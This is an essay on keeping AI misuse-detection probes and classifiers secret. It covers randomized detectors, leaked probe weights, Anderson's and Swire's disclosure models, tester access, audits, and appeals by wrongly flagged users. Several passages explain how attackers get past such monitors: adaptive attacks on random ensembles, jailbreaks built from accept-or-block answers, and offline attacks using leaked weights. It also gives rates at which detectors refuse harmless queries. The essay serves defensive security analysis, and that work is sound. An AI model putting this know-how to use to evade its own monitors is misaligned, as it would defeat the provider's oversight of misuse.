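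*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), another early proposal, came closer to drawing probes at random. It picked ten neural networks from a pool of 100 for each prediction. An attacker who knew which ten would be used could defeat them completely, but a fresh draw resisted the attack better. The number of possible draws matters much less than how many networks share a weakness. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten networks from 100, but an image that fools 80 of the 100 would fool a majority of the chosen ten in about 97% of draws. According to the paper, an attacker could also query the random system, use its answers to train a similar group of networks and develop attacks on those.

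Testing a random defence is difficult too. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied a system that chose at random between two image classifiers and had appeared about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single well-defended one. They showed that the standard test, which averages over the two classifiers, can miss successful attacks. One change to an image may fool the first classifier and a different change the second, while the average of the two changes fools neither. A real attacker could use either change and succeed half the time. Under an attack that took this into account, the random system did worse than the single classifier.

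These attackers had the classifiers' weights and could average over random choices on their own computers, at no risk. An attacker who faces a hidden probe has to average by sending queries, and the provider can count how many are flagged. If randomness made UK AISI's attack ten times as long, the queries would cost about $3,300 instead of $330, which is still cheap. But under the three-flag rule in the earlier example, the attacker would lose about 1.1 million accounts instead of 110,000. Randomness adds much more protection when the provider also bans accounts.

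The provider can also choose the probe using a secret key and the text of the request, so that the same request always gets the same probe and repeating it exactly reveals nothing new. The attacker then has to average over slightly different wordings, which gives less precise estimates because the wordings also differ in how harmful they look. Assigning one probe to each account has a similar effect, but an attacker with several resold accounts could compare their verdicts.

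### Recovering from a leak

If a probe's weights leak, the provider can compute new ones quickly. Google's researchers trained on about 3,200 examples and passed over the data 1,000 times. With 4,096 numbers per example, training a linear probe this way would need fewer than 100 billion arithmetic operations, which take a modern graphics processor well under a second. If the probe scored every token separately, with a thousand tokens per example, training would still take only seconds or minutes. Most of the time needed to replace the probe would go into choosing a new threshold and checking the false positive rate on real traffic.

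Replacing a leaked watermark key takes longer because the provider has to fine-tune the guarded model again. This took about four hours on one graphics processor for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and larger models take more work. Each new key also produces a slightly different model, which the provider has to test before customers can use it.

A replacement key is unrelated to the old one, but a retrained linear probe is nearly a copy of the probe that leaked. An attacker who has the old weights could keep using them to develop attacks that work almost as well on the new probe. For the replacement to make a real difference, the provider has to change the training data or the type of detector.

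Bailey and colleagues found that adding known attacks to the training data did not stop new attacks from succeeding. Their retrained monitors caught every earlier attack, but attackers who could study each new monitor were still finding ways past it after 70 rounds. A provider that kept the new probe secret would be better off, since attackers would have to guess what had changed. But it might not have the attacks to train on, because someone who used leaked weights to perfect an attack offline would not have triggered any flags. The provider would then have to produce similar attacks itself.

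A leak may do less damage where the attacker needs a precise result. Revankar and colleagues attacked their own probe with several methods, including an automated search that used the model's gradients. Every attack that hid the encoding from the probe also corrupted the encoded data. Encoded data is useless if a few characters are wrong, but advice in ordinary prose can still be useful after a lot of rewording. A leaked probe for dangerous advice is therefore probably easier to exploit.

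A provider could prepare for a leak by training a second detector of a different type, on different data, and keeping it off live traffic until it is needed. Attackers would have had no chance to learn from its verdicts, and the provider could switch to it as soon as it discovered the leak. The spare might still miss some of the same misuse as the leaked probe. Before relying on it, the provider could use the leaked weights to develop attacks on the old probe and measure how many the spare catches.

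## Secrecy compared with outside scrutiny

A provider that hides its probe makes attackers work harder, but it also loses the help of outsiders who might have found and reported weaknesses. Security researchers have argued for decades about which effect is larger, mostly for ordinary software, where weaknesses are coding mistakes that a programmer can correct. Weaknesses in a probe are harder to correct, and in some cases this changes which effect is larger.

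### Anderson's model of openness

The best-known model comes from the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). It assumes that testers find bugs at random and that the vendor fixes each bug they find. If an hour of testing finds bug $i$ at an average rate $E_i$, the bug survives $t$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-E_i t}$. The easy bugs go first and the hard ones remain. In a large system, the rate at which attackers succeed after $t$ hours of testing is then roughly

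$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the original quality of the code.

Now suppose that hiding the code makes bugs $\lambda$ times harder to find. If the testers could see the code and the attackers can't, the attackers' success rate falls to $K/\lambda t$. But if the testers also worked without the code, their $t$ hours achieved only as much as $t/\lambda$ hours with it, and the two effects cancel:

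$$E \approx \frac{K}{\lambda \times (t/\lambda)} = \frac{K}{t}$$

The table uses a $\lambda$ of 20 and a $K/t$ of one success per 1,000 hours of attack. Anderson covers the first three cases, and the same formula gives the fourth.

| Who can see inside the system | Average attack time per success |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 1,000 hours |
| Neither | 1,000 hours |
| Testers only | 20,000 hours |
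| Attackers only | 50 hours |

The last row describes a detector whose weights leaked after testers had examined it only from the outside. The third row shows why to give selected testers more access than the public has.

The first two rows are equal only under ideal conditions. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that some readers had taken this result as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. His 2002 paper had already listed ways in which real systems depart from the model, and probes depart from it in at least two.

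The model is based on the assumption that finding a bug leads to removing it. Bailey and colleagues found that retraining monitors on known attacks did not stop new attacks. If repairs achieve so little, openness helps attackers more than it helps the provider.

A system may also have many weaknesses that are each very hard to find. Anderson gives the example of a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and can find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about one in a thousand. Testing therefore hardly helps, even if the testers can see inside the system. Making every bug 20 times harder to find would still raise the attacker's time to 20,000 hours. People can phrase a harmful request in an enormous number of ways,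 so a probe may be closer to this example than to the ideal case. If so, hiding the probe has a benefit that better testing can't replace.

Evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that their finders had published in full with attacks on flaws disclosed to fewer people. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets. According to a London School of Economics summary, the total number of attacks was about the same, because attackers also gave up sooner. The researchers infer that publication made defenders install countermeasures faster. A provider that published its probe's weights could expect earlier attacks, but they would end sooner only if the provider had a working repair.

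### Swire's conditions for hiding a defence

The US law professor Peter Swire (2004) argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that software experts tend to distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it because the two groups face different conditions. In his model, disclosure helps most when attackers learn little they don't already know and many separate defenders can use the information to improve, and is most harmful when it gives attackers new information without helping defenders.

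An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains the main factors using the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against someone who can come back many times or tell friends where it is, unless the owner keeps moving it. Probes do well on some of these factors and badly on others.

The security researcher Aitel (2004) objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that the word "attack" covers two activities. Attackers usually study a program on their own machines, where they can run it as often as they like, before they target anyone else's system. Swire replied that they can't do this when the program runs only on someone else's computer. Aitel's point applies to a probe on a public model, but Swire's reply holds if the model is closed.

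Swire contrasts a pit trap, which is exposed once someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which can record a trespasser many times without being noticed. A probe that blocks requests is like the pit, because the attacker learns something from every block. A probe that flags requests silently is like the camera, so on Swire's account secrecy helps it much more.

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, replied that defenders find it hard to judge how much attackers learn, and make bad decisions when they underestimate it. Swire agreed that this is often hard to judge. UK AISI defeated two commercial classifiers using only their accept-or-block answers, which a provider might have expected to be almost useless to an attacker.

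A finished jailbreak is text, so one skilled person can share it with thousands of others. This makes secrecy less useful, but it still helps. The security experts Swire interviewed told him that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow instructions they don't understand. If one step fails, they can't work out why. The provider can also see jailbreaks posted in public and look for them in its traffic.

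A provider runs its probe on its own servers, so it can replace a flawed probe quickly and without telling anyone. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in its software, it has to tell millions of customers, and attackers hear about it too. No outside users need information about the probe to protect themselves, so the provider's situation resembles the military case, in which Swire expects disclosure to help attackers more than defenders. Replacing the probe helps less if the new one is nearly a copy of the old one.

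Together, these factors favour secrecy most for a silent probe on a closed model, and least for a probe that blocks requests to a public model. Aitel complained that Swire's general claim lacked evidence and never defined "effective". That criticism is fair if the factors are used to make forecasts. They are more useful for finding conditions a provider can change, such as the number of queries it allows.

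### Secrecy as an extra layer

People disagree about how much credit to give secrecy when judging whether a system is safe, though few argue that a provider should publish its probe's weights.

The argument for giving secrecy some credit is that hiding the weights and scores forces an attacker to build a substitute, buy accounts or send many more queries. Some attackers will give up, especially those with little skill or money. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were meant to stop less skilled attackers with small query budgets, who would struggle to implement an attack like the institute's. A safeguard can stop such attackers even if a government laboratory can defeat it.

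*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replied to Swire that everyone keeps secrets and the question is which ones to rely on. A defender who draws a key at random can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but nobody can calculate this for a hidden design. Similarly, a provider that hides a probe's weights can't calculate how long an outsider would need to train a good enough substitute.

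The provider can, however, estimate Anderson's $\lambda$ for a detector from the ratio of the times similar testers take to succeed with and without the probe's scores or weights. The estimate would apply only to those testers and their methods, so it is much weaker than a calculation about a random key, but it is better than a guess. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published such a comparison for a deployed probe.

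Without that ratio, a good test result can mislead if the weights later leak. Suppose that testers with ordinary access attack a system for 1,700 hours, about as long as Anthropic's red-teamers did, and find no universal jailbreak. If successes come at random at a steady rate, the provider can be 95% confident that attackers with that access would succeed less than about once every 570 hours.

| How much faster the weights make the search | Shortest average time per jailbreak that the test leaves open |
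|---|---|
| Not at all | 570 hours |
| 20 times | 28 hours |
| 1,000 times | 34 minutes |

The same successful test result could occur in any row. A provider that had tested only from the outside would not learn which row applied until after the leak, when it had the least time to respond.

As long as a probe's weights stay secret, a test that gives testers the weights exaggerates the present danger, because real attackers don't have them. A provider that reports only results from tests without the weights is reporting today's risk, and it should say so. It also needs results from tests with the weights to decide how carefully to guard them and whether to prepare a second detector.

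Companies have reasons besides security for not letting testers see inside their systems. Anderson points out that testers with inside access find more bugs, which the vendor then has to pay to fix. He also describes vendors who kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One vendor had nine months' notice before his team published a flaw, and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a provider hides details only to stop attackers.

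### Access for chosen testers

A provider can get much of the benefit of openness by showing its detector to a few people it trusts. In Anderson's terms, this moves the system towards the third row of the first table, where only testers can see inside. If $\lambda$ is 20, testers with the weights would find as many flaws in 200 hours as they would in 4,000 hours without them.

Anderson thought such an advantage would soon disappear for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside users would test it for much longer than the vendor's staff. Misuse detectors get far less outside testing, because most people who look for jailbreaks either work for a small programme or don't want to report what they find. A few well-informed testers could therefore make a large difference.

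Bug bounties have mostly given testers ordinary access, as Anthropic's did for its January 2026 system. Bounties add a financial incentive and more testers, and different testers find different weaknesses, but bounties leave $\lambda$ unknown.

Government testers at UK AISI were exempt from bans during their February 2026 attack. This removed one of the provider's protections, but the scores stayed secret. The institute said then that in two years of testing it had found jailbreaks for every model it had tried.

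Testers had more access in other government tests, according to Anthropic. It reported in September 2025 that it had given testers from the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, details of how its safeguards were built and direct access to classifier scores. Anthropic said the scores helped the testers refine their attacks. The classifiers it had described publicly by then were separate language models rather than probes, so this is evidence that a provider can share scores with outsiders, but it is not a test of Anthropic's probes.

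| Testers | What they had | What they lacked, or did not report having |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teamers, January 2026 system | API access, sample questions, grading rubrics | Probe weights and scores |
| UK AISI, attack published in February 2026 | Accept-or-block answers, exemption from bans | Classifier weights and scores |
| UK and US institutes, tests reported in September 2025 | Classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design | Classifier weights |

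Each person with a copy of the weights could leak them, but testers don't need a copy. The provider can keep the weights on its own servers and return scores to approved accounts, which lets it log every query and withdraw access at any time. Testers couldn't compute gradients this way, so their results would underestimate what someone with leaked weights could do. For a linear probe on a closed model, the provider could correct most of this underestimate by running the testers' own attack programs on its servers.

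UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results before announcing them, then published the general method without the code or the working attacks. Customers and other providers learned that the safeguards had a serious weakness, while people who wanted to exploit it still had weeks or months of work to do. This arrangement depends on the tester being free to publish eventually, because a company that could veto publication would have less reason to fix the weakness quickly.

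Outside auditors may soon examine AI companies more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the six companies again in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January.

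It isn't yet clear whether those auditors will see the weights, scores or logs of misuse detectors. An audit of controls may only check that a company has a testing procedure and follows it, which wouldn't show how the detector performs once its weights are known. The January standards could settle this by requiring at least one test with inside access. The commitments are voluntary for now, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making them binding.

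### What a flagged user can contest

Even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless queries if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 92% of these and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In a million queries, it would flag about nine harmful queries and 500 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be mistakes. The real share of harmful traffic is not public, and it may be much higher on some subjects.

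Better detectors make fewer mistakes. Anthropic says its original classifiers increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The newer system's rate of 0.05% would still mean 500,000 refusals in a billion queries. A refusal is a nuisance for most people, but someone who is flagged repeatedly can lose an account they need for work.

Hidden detectors make these mistakes hard to challenge. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about their own method in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*. They warn that internal detectors could enforce policies that users might contest, and that hidden monitoring without clear disclosure could become opaque surveillance. They say a wider system must provide transparency, due process and oversight, and they leave decisions about thresholds, logging and responses to alarms with the provider.

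Not all of this secrecy hinders users. A biologist whose question about vaccines was blocked could not learn why from a list of several thousand weights. To appeal, the biologist needs to know that the question was flagged and under which rule, and needs a person to read the exchange and judge it against that rule. The reviewer doesn't have to reveal the score or even look at it. Claude Fable 5's API already returns a category with each block, so a provider can give users this information while keeping the weights secret.

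Silent flags are the main obstacle to appeals, because people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. But secrecy also adds the most security when flags are silent. A provider could reduce this conflict between security and appeals by keeping individual flags silent but telling users about any penalty that follows, including the rule involved, and letting them appeal before their account is permanently closed. An attacker would then learn that some earlier query had triggered a flag, but not which one.

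Swire took a similar view in 2001 of Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting email. He argued that security alone probably didn't justify making it open, but that accountability might. For a misuse probe, accountability doesn't require publishing the weights. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether the probe flags harmless questions from nurses, or from people writing in Arabic, more often than those from other users, and could publish the rates without helping attackers much.
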